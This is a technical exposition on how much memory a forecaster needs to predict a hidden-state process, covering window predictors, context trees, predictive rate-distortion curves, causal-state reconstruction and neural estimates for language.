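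The proof starts from Birch's lower bound on the entropy rate, which assumes that the observer also knows the hidden state at the start of the window. The loss is at most the gap between h_ℓ and this bound, and the gap measures how much the starting state still matters to the next symbol. Travers then considers two copies of the hidden chain that start in different states and emit the same symbols. Certain words give the copies a chance to reach the same state, after which they move together. As the window grows, the probability that it contains few such words falls exponentially. In all other windows, the chance that the copies are still in different states falls exponentially too.

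A simple procedure tests whether a model is path-mergeable. It marks every pair of states that can reach a common state on one symbol, then every pair that can reach a marked pair on one symbol, and repeats the second step until it can mark no more. If every pair is marked, the model is path-mergeable. Travers also shows that nearly all large models are path-mergeable if their possible transitions are chosen at random. The explicit rate, however, can be much slower than the true one. For Mess3, with each symbol taken as the signal for its own state, the formula guarantees only that the loss eventually falls by about 2% per symbol.

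Exponential decay is consistent with the lower bounds of Sharan and colleagues, because they choose a new generator for each level of accuracy. In the example with ten copied bits, the loss stays at 0.01 bits for every window of up to 989 symbols and can fall only for longer windows.

### Windows for Mess3

The table follows from applying Bayes' rule to every word of up to four symbols, starting from even odds. The entropy rate is about 1.145 bits.

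| Window length | Number of words | Entropy of window (bits) | Uncertainty about next symbol (bits) | One-step loss (bits) | General bound, E/(ℓ + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.585 | 0.440 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.237 | 0.092 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.82 | 1.173 | 0.028 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.00 | 1.151 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.15 | 1.147 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

The losses shown add up to 0.568 bits, so the losses up to the fourth symbol account for almost all of the excess entropy. After the first step, each further symbol reduces the loss by a factor of three or four. Both exponential guarantees are far too loose, because they allow for a run of unhelpful symbols that almost never occurs.

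A window of three symbols is about as accurate as the nine cells described earlier, but it needs 27 memory states instead of nine and has an entropy of 4.0 bits instead of 2.6.

Many of those states record distinctions that barely affect the forecast. After AAA, the belief in state A is 0.988, and also knowing the symbol before these three can change it only to 0.989 or 0.984. Words that repeat one symbol three times make up 51% of the sequence but account for almost none of the improvement from remembering a fourth symbol. About three-quarters of the improvement comes from the 16% of words in which neighbouring symbols always differ, such as ABA and ABC.

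### When windows are wasteful

Cells merge two words whenever they lead to nearly the same belief. A window predictor keeps the words separate, and the extra memory this takes depends on how often different words lead to nearly the same belief.

It is greatest when each symbol gives little information about the hidden state and that state changes slowly. Take the two coins from the previous section, which land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose that someone swaps them once in a thousand tosses. If there was no swap during the last 20 tosses, only the number of heads among them matters, not their order. The window can hold about a million different words, but these lead to just 21 beliefs, apart from small corrections for a possible swap. The forecaster cannot store only the number of heads, because updating it requires the result of the toss about to leave the window. A rounded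 Bayes filter with suitable representatives avoids this problem by letting old evidence fade gradually.

At the other extreme, words and cells can coincide. In the version of Mess3 whose hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.33, beliefs form the nested clusters described earlier, one for each recent word, and each cluster is less than a hundredth the size of the one around it. Dividing the beliefs into 3^ℓ clusters is the same as remembering the last ℓ symbols. A forecaster gains little by using cells instead of words, because different words lead to nearby beliefs only when the clusters are much smaller than the required accuracy.

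More generally, windows are efficient if every symbol shrinks the range of possible beliefs by about the same factor and different symbols send beliefs to different places. The ordinary Mess3 process falls between the two extremes. Its symbols are informative, but an A that matches the symbols before it determines the belief much more precisely than one that differs from them.

### Contexts of different lengths

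A predictor can keep the simplicity of windows and avoid some of the waste by looking further back only when it helps. In 1996 Ron, Singer and Tishby studied predictors of this type, which store a tree of contexts. The predictor reads backwards from the latest symbol until it reaches the end of a branch, then uses the forecast stored there. To build the tree from data, an algorithm starts with short contexts and extends one only if the longer context is common enough to measure and noticeably changes the forecast.

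The simple non-unifilar source suits this design well. Reading backwards, the forecaster can stop at the first 0, because earlier symbols don't affect the forecast. With a limit of ten symbols, the tree has 11 contexts, one for each possible position of the last 0 and one for ten 1s in a row. The full window gives the same forecasts but has 144 possible words, since the source never emits two 0s in a row.

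For Mess3, the reduction is smaller. A sensible tree uses the last two symbols if they agree and adds a third if they differ. It has 3 two-symbol contexts and 18 three-symbol contexts, 21 in all, and its one-step loss is 0.007 bits, compared with 0.006 for all 27 three-symbol words. The forecaster can always update the context, because the next context never includes a symbol that the current one has dropped.

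A tree can merge words only if they end in the same way. With the two coins, a head followed by a tail gives the same evidence as a tail followed by a head, but the two sequences lie on different branches because they end in different symbols. Merging them requires a machine whose memory states represent beliefs instead of recent words.

### Acting on a window

A controller choosing actions in a system with hidden states must also decide how long a window to remember, but its window contains recent actions as well as observations. Each extra step in the window multiplies the number of possible windows by the number of actions times the number of possible observations. The controller can treat each window as a state in an ordinary decision problem and find the best action for each by working backwards from the final step.

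How long the window must be depends on how much the observations reveal. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* measures this by a number γ. If two beliefs about the present state differ by some amount, the resulting probabilities for the observation must differ by at least γ times that amount. For Mess3, γ is 0.775, the difference between 0.85 and 0.075. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) restates the theorem and uses it for controllers who must first learn how the system behaves. Starting from even odds over n states, a window brings the belief within ε of the exact one, on average, if its length is at least a constant times

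log(n/ε)/γ⁴.

A second form of the bound has γ² in place of γ⁴ and an extra logarithmic factor.

This formula does not depend on the hidden state's tendency to forget. If the hidden state of Mess3 moved to each of the other states with probability 0.001, the contraction argument would guarantee only a 0.4% fall in the loss per symbol, but γ would still be 0.775. For the two coins, γ is 0.2 and 1/γ⁴ is 625, so the formula is much less useful when observations are weak.

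Because the window length grows with the logarithm of n, the number of windows grows as n raised to a power that is logarithmic in n. This growth is quasipolynomial, which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than exponential. The planning paper also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better if the exponential time hypothesis is true. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many three-variable conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number of variables.

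The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm found by an AI model and a proof formalized in Lean, and OpenAI had announced a separate refutation the day before. The planning algorithm still works, but the argument that it is optimal relied on the hypothesis, so a faster one may exist. A faster planning algorithm is unlikely to follow directly from the new results. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

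*Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) takes almost the opposite approach, and relies on the hidden state to forget. It uses Boyen and Koller's mixing rate, here called δ, and a similar quantity δ′, the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. If

(1 − δ)(2 − δ′) < 1,

errors in the belief shrink exponentially on average, and a controller who uses a longer window comes exponentially closer to the best possible result. The factor 1 − δ is the shrinkage from a hidden move, and 2 − δ′ allows for the most that an observation can magnify an error. The condition holds automatically if δ is above 1/2. Otherwise it requires noisy observations, since revealing ones can magnify errors more.

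Mess3 fails this test even though its window loss falls exponentially. Its δ is 0.15, so δ′ would have to be above 0.82, but δ′ is 0.225 and the product is 1.51. The symbols of Mess3 are too informative for this guarantee, although they suit the other one well. The slowly swapped coins also fail, with a δ of 0.002, a δ′ of 0.8 and a product of 1.2.

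## The least memory needed for a given accuracy

Windows, cells and rounded filters each achieve some combination of memory and loss, but none of them shows how much better another design could be. The predictive rate-distortion curve sets a limit for them all. For each permitted whole-future loss D, it gives the least information about the past that a feature must hold:

R(D) = minimum of I[past; feature] over all features with I[past; future | feature] ≤ D.

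The minimum is taken over all features, including those that depend partly on chance. Information about the past is the smallest of the three measures of memory introduced earlier, so R(D) is also a lower bound on the entropy of the memory and on the logarithm of its number of states.

A forecaster with no memory loses E, the excess entropy, so the curve meets the loss axis at E. A feature with no loss must separate all the causal states, so R(0) is the statistical complexity. The curve is convex between these ends because a forecaster can choose at random between two features and record which one they used, which gives the average of the two features' memory and loss. No feature can hold more information about the future than about the past, so R(D) is at least E − D.

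### Soft assignments of pasts to features

One way to trace the curve is to put a price β on each bit of loss and minimise

I[past; feature] + β × loss.

At the solution, β is the steepness of the curve, the rate at which memory must grow per bit of loss removed. Because the loss equals E − I[feature; future] and E is fixed, minimising memory plus β times the loss is the same as minimising I[past; feature] − β I[feature; future]. This is the objective of the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Still and colleagues apply the method to pasts and futures, with λ = 1/β as the weight on memory.

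Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the best probability of assigning a past to the feature value r:

p(r | past) = p(r) exp(−β D(P(future | past) ‖ P(future | r))) / Z(past).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The other two equations define p(r) as the average of p(r | past) over all pasts, and P(future | r) as the average forecast over the pasts assigned to r. Each equation depends on the others, so a solver has to cycle through them until their results agree.

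A past is therefore likely to go to a value that is common and has a similar forecast. When β is small, each past may go to any of several values, but as β grows large, almost every past goes to the value with the closest forecast.

The source that copies each bit from three places back, with a flip probability of 1/4, has a simple exact solution, in which the best feature is a noisy record of the last three bits. At β = 5.8, the forecaster records each bit wrongly 6% of the time. A recorded 1 then gives a probability of 0.719 that the copy will be a 1, compared with 0.75 for a true 1. When the true bit is 1, the forecast from a recorded 0 is 0.470 nats further off than the forecast from a recorded 1. The equation therefore requires the odds of a wrong record to be exp(−5.8 × 0.470), or about 1 to 15, which matches the 6% error rate.

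This noisy record holds 2 bits of information about the past and 0.431 bits about the future. An exact record of the last two bits also holds 2 bits about the past, but only 0.377 bits about the future. The noise helps because a rough indication of a bit's value improves prediction more, per bit of memory, than the final correction that makes it exact.

### Causal states in place of pasts

The equations involve whole pasts and whole futures, but causal states can replace the pasts. To see why, suppose we have any feature and use it to define a new one. For each actual past, we draw another past at random from the same causal state and use the old feature's value for that second past. All pasts in a causal state have the same forecast, so the new feature holds as much information about the future as the old one. It depends on the actual past only through the causal state, so it holds no more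 information about the past than the old one. Some optimal feature therefore depends on the causal state alone.

An observer's belief can also replace the past, because it determines the causal state. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) proves a similar result for communication systems that compress long batches of independent messages. Distinguishing between messages with the same predictive state does not improve the trade-off, provided that the measure of loss treats those messages the same.

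Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) also group futures that imply the same probabilities for the past. For the simple non-unifilar source, only two numbers remain, the count of 1s since the last 0 and the count of 1s until the next 0.

As β grows, the assignments become deterministic, and Still and colleagues prove that they approach the causal states. The penalty on memory matters even in this limit, because without it a forecaster who stored the entire past would do as well as one who stored only the causal state. With any positive λ, a perfect predictor that isn't minimal scores worse than the causal states by λ times its extra entropy.

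### Example curves

Still and colleagues computed curves for four processes, using pasts of three symbols and futures of two. The first process repeats 0011 forever. Its past contains two bits of information about the future, and capturing each bit requires one bit of memory. A two-state memory captures one of these bits by recording whether the next two symbols will be equal or different.

Each symbol in the Golden Mean Process is a fair coin toss, except that the symbol after a 0 is always a 1. The past contains 0.25 bits of information about the future, and a forecaster can capture all of it by remembering only the last symbol. This takes 0.92 bits of memory, compared with 2.25 bits for remembering the last three symbols.

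In the Even Process, 1s come in blocks of even length. It has two recurrent causal states, but the method found three, because after 111 one cannot tell whether the current block has had an even or odd number of 1s. The last process emits two random bits and then a bit that records whether they differ. Here the method found eight states, which take 2.98 bits of memory to capture only 0.23 bits about the next two symbols. Four states that use a third of that memory capture half of this information, and capturing 90% of it takes 70% of the memory.

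Longer blocks change the results for the last two processes. The whole future of the two-bits-and-a-check process determines its present causal state, because the checks eventually show where each group of three begins and what any remembered bit must have been. A feature's information about the future then equals its information about the causal state, so the exact curve is the straight line R(D) = E − D. Half of the predictive information requires exactly half of the memory, not a third. The total is 2.25 bits, about ten times the 0.23 bits found with short blocks. The Even Process also has a straight line, with a total of 0.918 bits instead of 0.292.

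Using longer blocks takes much more computation, because the number of possible pasts usually grows exponentially with their length. Marzen and Crutchfield avoid this by starting from the causal states. They compute curves for the Even Process, the simple non-unifilar source, a process with random insertions and a chaotic map.

The table compares the ends of the exact curves. Its last column gives the β at which it first becomes worthwhile to remember anything.

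| Process | Loss with no memory, E (bits) | Memory at zero loss (bits) | First β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 repeated | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Even Process | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Two bits and a check | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Golden Mean Process | 0.252 | 0.918 | 2.7 |
| Copying source, delay three | 0.566 | 3 | 4 |
| Simple non-unifilar source | 0.147 | 2.71 | 4.5 |
| Mess3 | 0.57 | infinite | at most 2.5 |

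### Slopes, bends and new features

No process has a first β below one, because no feature can hold more information about the future than about the past. A value of one means that each bit of memory can provide a full bit of predictive information. The simple non-unifilar source requires at least 4.5 bits of memory for each bit of predictive information.

That figure comes from a feature that occasionally raises a flag, and only after a 0. A 0 has probability 1/4, so each flag gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the past and 0.444 bits about the future, a ratio of 4.5. If the feature raises the flag after half of the 0s, it holds 0.29 bits about the past and 0.060 bits about the future, a ratio of 4.9. If it raises the flag after every 0, it holds 0.81 bits about the past and 0.133 bits about the future, a ratio of 6.1. The curve gets steeper because each further bit of memory adds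 less information about the future than the one before.

Along a straight stretch of the curve, many features tie at the same β. For the repeating 0011 process, memories with one, two and four states all tie at β = 1, so a program that varies β may jump from one end of the line to the other. Elsewhere, a new feature value can enter gradually. The slope is continuous at that point, but its rate of change can jump.

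*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a solution by Creutzig and others for linear systems with Gaussian noise. The feature retains a dimension of the system's state once β passes 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the past and the future in that dimension. In other processes, 1/ρ² for the strongest correlation is only an upper limit on the β at which a feature first becomes worthwhile, because it covers only features that shift the probabilities slightly. For the simple non-unifilar source, ρ is 0.386 and the limit is 6.7, well above the 4.5 at which the rare flag becomes worthwhile. The figure of 2.5 for Mess3 is also an upper limit of this kind.

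### The curve when perfect prediction needs infinite memory

When the statistical complexity is infinite, the curve still meets the loss axis at E, but R(D) grows without limit as D approaches zero. R(D) is finite for every positive D because finitely many cells can achieve any positive loss.

The simplest exact example has continuous values. Suppose that each value of a process is ρ times the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise. Only the latest value matters for prediction, but storing it exactly takes infinitely many bits. The best feature is a noisy copy of it, and with R bits of information about the past the loss is

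½ log₂(1 + ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × 2^(−2R)).

For ρ = 0.8, the loss is 0.737 bits with no memory, then 0.265, 0.076, 0.020 and 0.005 bits with one, two, three and four bits of memory. Each further bit eventually divides the loss by four, so halving the loss then takes another half a bit of memory.

Beliefs about a hidden Markov model can lie on a fractal instead of a line. Kawabata and Dembo (1994), in *The rate-distortion dimension of sets and measures*, study the compression of independent samples from a fractal. If m is the permitted mean squared error, their result implies that the information required grows as

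(D₁/2) log₂(1/m),

where D₁ is the information dimension. Cells of width ε show where the half comes from. Their labels have an entropy of about D₁ log₂(1/ε), and their squared error is about ε², so log₂(1/ε) is half of log₂(1/m). *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (2017) accordingly defines the rate-distortion dimension as twice the coefficient of log(1/m). Kawabata and Dembo prove that no code, however it uses randomness, can achieve slower growth.

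The growth in memory depends on how the probability is spread over the fractal as well as on the fractal's shape. For the Sierpinski triangle, halving the squared error takes 0.79 more bits of memory when the three probabilities are equal, but only 0.46 more when they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

This result applies to prediction when the whole-future loss is comparable to the squared error in the belief. For Mess3, the two are within constant factors of each other by the inequalities from the section on cells, which also hold for random features. These factors change the required memory by only a fixed number of bits, so R(D) grows as (D₁/2) log₂(1/D) as D shrinks, the same rate as the entropy of the cell labels.

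If the curve is smooth at low loss, differentiating it also gives the slope, β ≈ D₁/(2D), with D in nats. For Mess3, D₁ is at most about 1.24, so at a loss of 0.01 bits the slope is up to about 90 bits of memory per bit of loss removed.

### Which conditions have proofs

R(D) depends only on the distribution of the belief at a single time, so it is unaffected by the dependence between successive beliefs. For Mess3, the only assumption is that the limit defining D₁ exists. If it did not, the memory required could grow at different rates over different ranges of loss, but the same inequalities would still relate those rates to the squared-error curve.

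For other finite generators, the upper bound on R(D) requires belief probabilities to stay bounded away from zero. Without this condition, the only guarantee is the weaker bound of D₁ log₂(1/D) from Marzen and Crutchfield's 2017 paper.

The lower bound on R(D) instead requires that any two different beliefs give different forecasts for some fixed number of future symbols. Jurgens and Crutchfield's two-state model of a biased coin fails this condition, and its R(D) is zero. In such cases, the relevant dimension is what they call the statistical complexity dimension, which is the information dimension of the smallest set of features that predicts perfectly.

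### From the curve to a working machine

No machine can do better than the curve, but some points on it may be unachievable. Marzen and Crutchfield's 2014 paper later appeared as *Predictive Rate-Distortion for Infinite-Order Markov Processes*, which claimed that the curve separates achievable sensors from unachievable ones. In a correction to that paper, Marzen and Crutchfield (2021) withdrew the claim as an error.

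One obstacle is that the curve measures information, whereas a device needs enough storage for all its memory states. The noisy record of the copying source holds 2 bits of information about the past, but it has eight possible values, so it takes 3 bits to store.

This gap can widen as the error falls. With N labels, the smallest squared error falls as N^(−2/Q), where Q is the quantization dimension, so each halving of the error adds Q/2 bits to log₂ N but only D₁/2 bits to the information required. On the Sierpinski triangle with unequal probabilities, reducing the squared error a thousandfold adds about 6.5 bits to log₂ N and 4.6 bits to the information required.

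The other obstacle is updating, because a point on the curve describes a feature at one moment, computed from the whole past. Feng and Meng show how much memory updating can require, using the copying source with a long delay n. The probability that the next n bits are all 1s depends only on the number of 1s among the last n. For n = 512, this count takes ten bits to write down, but a machine that always keeps it exactly needs 512 bits of memory, because each update requires the value of the bit about to leave the window. If the count may have a root-mean-square error of about 2.5, describing it takes at most 2.2 bits of information, by the standard Gaussian bound. Their machine for this accuracy uses 47 bits, not counting its clock. They prove that the memory required is of order n/(1 + E²) + log n when the squared error E² is well below the variance of the count.

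Updating requires much less extra memory for a process like Mess3, whose observers forget old errors. The distance between a rounded Bayes filter's belief and the exact belief stays below a fixed multiple of the cell size ε. Given the exact belief's cell, the filter's belief can therefore be in only a limited number of nearby cells, however small ε is. The entropy of the filter's memory exceeds that of the exact cell label by at most a constant, and the filter's loss is still of order ε². A machine that updates itself therefore needs about D₁/2 more bits of entropy for each halving of the loss, the same rate as the curve.

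The best growth rate for such a machine is less certain when memory is measured by the number of states. The earlier bounds place it only between Q/2 and D₀/2 bits per halving. Feng and Meng's lower bounds allow a different set of forecasts at each time and don't require that a machine be able to move correctly between them, so they don't establish which processes have self-updating machines that match these bounds.

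They also give exact figures for one small example, an alarm with two hidden regimes. The regime changes with probability 1/5 at each step, and the alarm sounds with probability 0.1 in one regime and 0.9 in the other. A machine with 183 states is enough to keep the total expected loss over 10,000 symbols to at most 0.1 nats, and the best lower bound is 11 states. The least memory needed is therefore between four and eight bits.

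## Computing the trade-off and fitting finite models to data

The exact curves in the previous section come from processes simple enough to solve by hand. For most others, an analyst has to compute the curve numerically. If the generator is known, the main difficulties are the infinite number of beliefs and the many local optima. If the analyst has only a sample of symbols, its length also limits how much memory is worth using.

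### Computing the curve for a known generator

For a hidden Markov model with known matrices, the calculation has six steps:

1. Generate a long sequence, update the exact belief after each symbol, and record the beliefs once the effect of the starting belief has faded.
2. Divide these beliefs into N cells, and record each cell's probability and average belief.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of every possible future of L symbols from each average belief. This gives a table with N rows and one column per future.
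4. Choose β and a number K of feature values, and assign each cell to the K values with random probabilities.
5. Calculate how common each feature value is and what forecast it implies, then reassign the cells by the exponential rule from the previous section. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.
6. Record the memory and the loss, change β, and start again.

For Mess3, the next four symbols contain all but about 0.003 bits of what the past reveals about the future, so 81 columns are enough. With 1,000 cells and 50 feature values, each round of step 5 takes about four million multiplications.

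Working with words instead of beliefs takes much more computation. Marzen and Crutchfield put the practical limit at a table of about 100,000 rows and columns, which allows binary pasts and futures of at most 16 symbols. The Even Process has only two states, but capturing 90% of its excess entropy already requires pasts and futures of eight symbols each.

Grouping beliefs into cells can raise the computed curve above the true one but never lower it, because any feature computed from the cell label is also a feature of the past. Cutting the future short can also only raise the curve, provided that the analyst computes the loss as the full excess entropy minus the information captured. The smallest loss on the computed curve is that of the cell label itself. With the nine cells used earlier for Mess3, this could be as high as 0.035 bits, so studying smaller losses requires finer cells.

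This argument assumes that the matrices are exact. Marzen and Crutchfield approximated the simple non-unifilar source with a ten-state machine, and left open how errors in a model affect its curve.

### Why the updates get stuck

Step 5 adapts the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto discovered independently in 1972 for ordinary lossy compression. In that setting, the penalty for representing one item by another is fixed in advance, so the problem is convex and every local optimum is global. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) credits Csiszár with the rigorous proof that the algorithm converges. In prediction, the penalty depends on the forecast attached to each feature value, and these forecasts change with the assignments. The updates still converge, as *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical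 Relevance Bases* notes, but possibly to a poor solution.

The simple non-unifilar source gives an example at β = 6. If all the feature values start with nearly the same forecast, each update shrinks the small differences between them by at least 10%, because β is below the threshold of 6.7 given by the strongest correlation between past and future. The updates therefore end with no memory. But a feature that raises a flag after half of the 0s lowers the combined total of memory and loss by about 0.07 bits compared with having no memory. The updates can reach such a feature only if they start with at least one forecast that is very different from the others.

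The usual remedy is to try many starting points. For each β, Marzen and Crutchfield ran 300 updates from each of 500 random starts and kept the best result. If the resulting curve was not monotonic, they used 5,000 starts with 500 updates each. For the Mess3 table above, the smaller search would take about 600 billion multiplications per value of β.

An analyst can also start at a high β with a separate feature value for every cell, then lower β gradually and use each solution as the next starting point. Starting at a high β is usually risky because there are many local optima, but here the best feature at very high β is known in advance. None of these methods guarantees the best solution. The general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known.

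### Reconstructing causal states from a sample

Without the matrices, an analyst can try to recover the causal states directly. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, describe an algorithm called Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction (CSSR). It starts with a single state, as if the symbols were independent, and adds states only when the data require them.

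The algorithm extends histories by one older symbol at a time and tests whether each added symbol changes the distribution of the next symbol. If not, the longer history stays in the same state as the shorter one. If so, the algorithm moves it to another state with a matching distribution, or to a new state if there is none. A state can contain histories with different endings, unlike a branch of a context tree.

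Once the histories reach a chosen maximum length, the algorithm splits any state containing two histories that move to different states on the same symbol. It repeats this until the current state and the next symbol always determine the next state. The running time is the sum of a term proportional to the sample size and a term that can grow exponentially with the maximum history length.

Shalizi and Shalizi prove that the probability of recovering the wrong states goes to zero as the sample grows, if the process has finitely many causal states and each contains some history of limited length. Once the states are recovered correctly, the error in the forecast probabilities falls as 1/√T for a sample of T symbols.

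When there are infinitely many causal states, the number that CSSR finds depends on the sample. In the simple non-unifilar source, for example, a run of exactly n 1s and a longer run differ in their chance of a 0 next by 1/((n + 1)(n + 3)) on average. This difference shrinks as n grows, and the runs that would reveal it become rarer. At a significance level of 0.001, a test can typically separate the two cases once the sample reaches about

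2.6 × 2ⁿ⁺³ (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) symbols.

The sample therefore supports about four states at 10,000 symbols, six at 100,000, eight at a million and ten at ten million. A maximum history length of ℓ also caps the number of states at ℓ + 1, whatever the sample size. Each model may predict well, but these counts do not approach a true number of states, because the process has infinitely many.

For Mess3, the number of states can grow much faster. Many histories have forecasts too similar to separate, so CSSR first puts them in the same state. But a later symbol can move their belief states apart, and CSSR then has to split the state to keep its transitions consistent. In the worst case, it keeps splitting until every history has its own state, which amounts to a window predictor. Longer histories don't help if they are too rare to measure. Shalizi and Shalizi put the maximum length at about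 (log₂ T)/h, or 17 symbols for a million symbols of Mess3.

### Building in the update

Unlike CSSR, the rate-distortion calculation does not ensure that a machine can update its features. Marzen and Crutchfield warn that a machine built from such features is unlikely to be unifilar and may not generate the original process.

Still proposed a recursive information bottleneck method in 2014. *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference* (Hahn and Futrell, 2019) describes it as compressing information about the past repeatedly instead of at a single moment, so that each step compresses the old memory together with the new symbol.

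If the generator is known, the analyst can run a K-state machine alongside it and calculate the forecast for every pair of old memory state and new symbol. Applying the assignment rule to these pairs gives a new table of moves. With nine memory states and the three symbols of Mess3, there are only 27 pairs to sort into nine states, however long the past is. As with a rounded Bayes filter, changing the moves can make the machine worse, so the analyst should recalculate its loss after each round.

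*What to Preserve in Recursive Computation* (2026) extends the idea to branching computations that apply the same compression at every step and have to predict an outcome at the end. It pairs each step with an event the learner can observe at that step. The compressed state should give the same distribution for this event as the full state, so the learner can check the compression at each step before the final outcome is known.

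### Estimating the curve with neural networks

Hahn and Futrell wanted to estimate the curve for human language, which has thousands of words and no known generator. A table of word sequences would be far too large, and most sequences in new text would be missing from it. They replaced the table with neural networks that can generalise from one sequence to another.

The first network reads the last 15 symbols and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. The feature is a random draw from this distribution. A second network uses the feature to forecast the next 15 symbols, and a third estimates how common each feature value is overall. Training minimises the log loss of the forecasts plus λ times the estimated memory, where λ = 1/β.

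An imperfect forecast can only increase the log loss, and an imperfect estimate of how common the features are can only increase the measured memory. Apart from sampling error, both figures are therefore upper bounds when measured on new data, and the lowest bound on each is the most accurate. Hahn and Futrell, however, estimate the information captured about the future by subtracting one log loss from another. Since both losses may be too high, the difference can be too high or too low.

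They first tested the method on the Even Process and the Random Insertion Process, using three million sequences of 30 symbols for each. Most of the 1,000 training runs on each process came close to the exact curve and did much better than clustering words of five symbols.

The Random Insertion Process also tests the features themselves. It has three causal states, A, B and C, with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Telling C apart from the other two takes 0.97 bits of memory and gives 0.97 bits of information about the future. Telling A from B takes another 0.55 bits but gives only 0.28, so it is worthwhile only when β is above 2. The networks' features formed two clusters at β = 1.67 and three at β = 4, matching the exact solution. Adding a symbol to the past moved the feature between clusters in the same way that the ε-machine moves between states.

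A harder test used 15 random symbols from an alphabet of three, followed by the same symbols in reverse. This process has 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, causal states. After training on three million sequences, the networks predicted new sequences almost perfectly, including from causal states they had never encountered, but the method overestimated the memory needed. With six million sequences, the memory estimate was also nearly right.

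Hahn and Futrell then applied the method to English text in which each word was replaced by its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The past contained about 1.6 bits of information about the future, but the features that captured nearly all of it held up to 29 bits about the past. For actual words in English, Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, they measured up to about 87 bits of memory, more than ten times the information about the future. In all five languages, prediction at first improved in proportion to the memory added, but the last improvements required extremely large increases in memory.

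For words, the memory in nats grew roughly as (ln β)^γ, with γ between 1.9 and 2.3. If beliefs about language had a fixed information dimension D₁, memory would eventually grow as (D₁/2) ln β, so γ would be 1. Applying that formula to the local slope of the English fit gives an effective dimension of about 20 at β = 20 and about 38 at β = 400. The number of independent details worth remembering seems to increase with the accuracy required.

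Hahn and Futrell conclude that the statistical complexity of language may be infinite. Their data cannot establish this, because a past of 15 words from a finite vocabulary has finite entropy, so the curve must eventually level off. The memory figures may also be too high, because the corpora had only one or two million words each and the method had already overestimated memory in the test with three million sequences.

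Tracing a curve this way takes about 120 training runs for each language. *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026) describes a way to avoid this for lossy compression in general. An additional network, called a hypernetwork, takes β as input and outputs the compressor's parameters, so the compressor doesn't have to be retrained for each β.

### Memory and the order of words

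Hahn, Degen and Futrell (2021), in *Modeling Word and Morpheme Order in Natural Language as an Efficient Trade-Off*, study a listener whose memory after each word depends only on that word and the previous memory. They measure memory by its entropy and difficulty by the log loss on the next word.

Let I_t be the information that a word gives about the word t places later, once the words between them are known. In terms of windows, it is h_(t−1) − h_t. A listener who uses this information has to carry it for t steps, and must do so for t different words at once. The paper proves that a memory with entropy of at most

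I₁ + 2I₂ + … + T·I_T

has a one-step loss of at least I_(T+1) + I_(T+2) + …, which is the loss of a T-word window. A language therefore needs less memory if the words that help predict each other are close together.

The theorem gives only a lower bound on memory, which can be far too low. For Mess3, it implies that a memory of 0.54 bits or less must lose at least 0.006 bits. The nine-state machine loses slightly more than this while using several times as much memory. As T grows, the sum in the theorem approaches the excess entropy, so the bound can never show that a process has infinite statistical complexity.

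Hahn and colleagues used the bound to compare word orders in 54 languages. They took sentences annotated with grammatical relations and reordered the words using randomly generated grammars. Each grammar had consistent rules, such as always placing the object before the verb. They generated at least ten grammars per language and trained neural networks to estimate I_t for the real and artificial orders.

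In 50 of the 54 languages, the real order had a better trade-off than most of the artificial ones, and in 42 of those 50 it was better than all of them. The differences were often less than one bit. The four languages outside the 50 were Latvian, North Sami, Polish and Slovak, which all have very free word order. Speakers of such languages often use word order to show what is new or already known in a conversation, and the artificial grammars did not include this. When the researchers added it to the artificial grammars for Czech, the advantage of the real order increased.

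Real word order also varies in ways that the artificial grammars cannot reproduce. To check that this variation did not explain the result, the researchers fitted a grammar of the same restricted type to each real language. In all 54 languages, the fitted grammar beat most of the random ones. The results suggest that word order makes prediction with limited memory easier, although the researchers compared lower bounds on memory and did not measure what listeners store.

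### How much memory a sample can support

Adding memory states reduces the loss from merging different pasts, but leaves less data for learning each forecast. Suppose that a machine has K memory states and must learn a separate forecast over k symbols for each. Estimating one forecast from m observations adds about (k − 1)/(2m) nats of log loss. A state with probability p provides pT observations in a sample of T symbols, but the machine uses its forecast only a fraction p of the time. The two factors cancel, so each state adds the same amount, and the total is about

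K(k − 1)/(2T) nats.

The table adds this estimation error to the one-step loss for several Mess3 predictors. The figures are approximate, especially where many states share a small sample.

| Memory | States | Loss with exact forecasts (bits) | Total, 1,000 symbols | Total, 10,000 symbols | Total, 100,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last symbol | 3 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| last two symbols | 9 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
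| last three symbols | 27 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| last four symbols | 81 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| nine-state machine | 9 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

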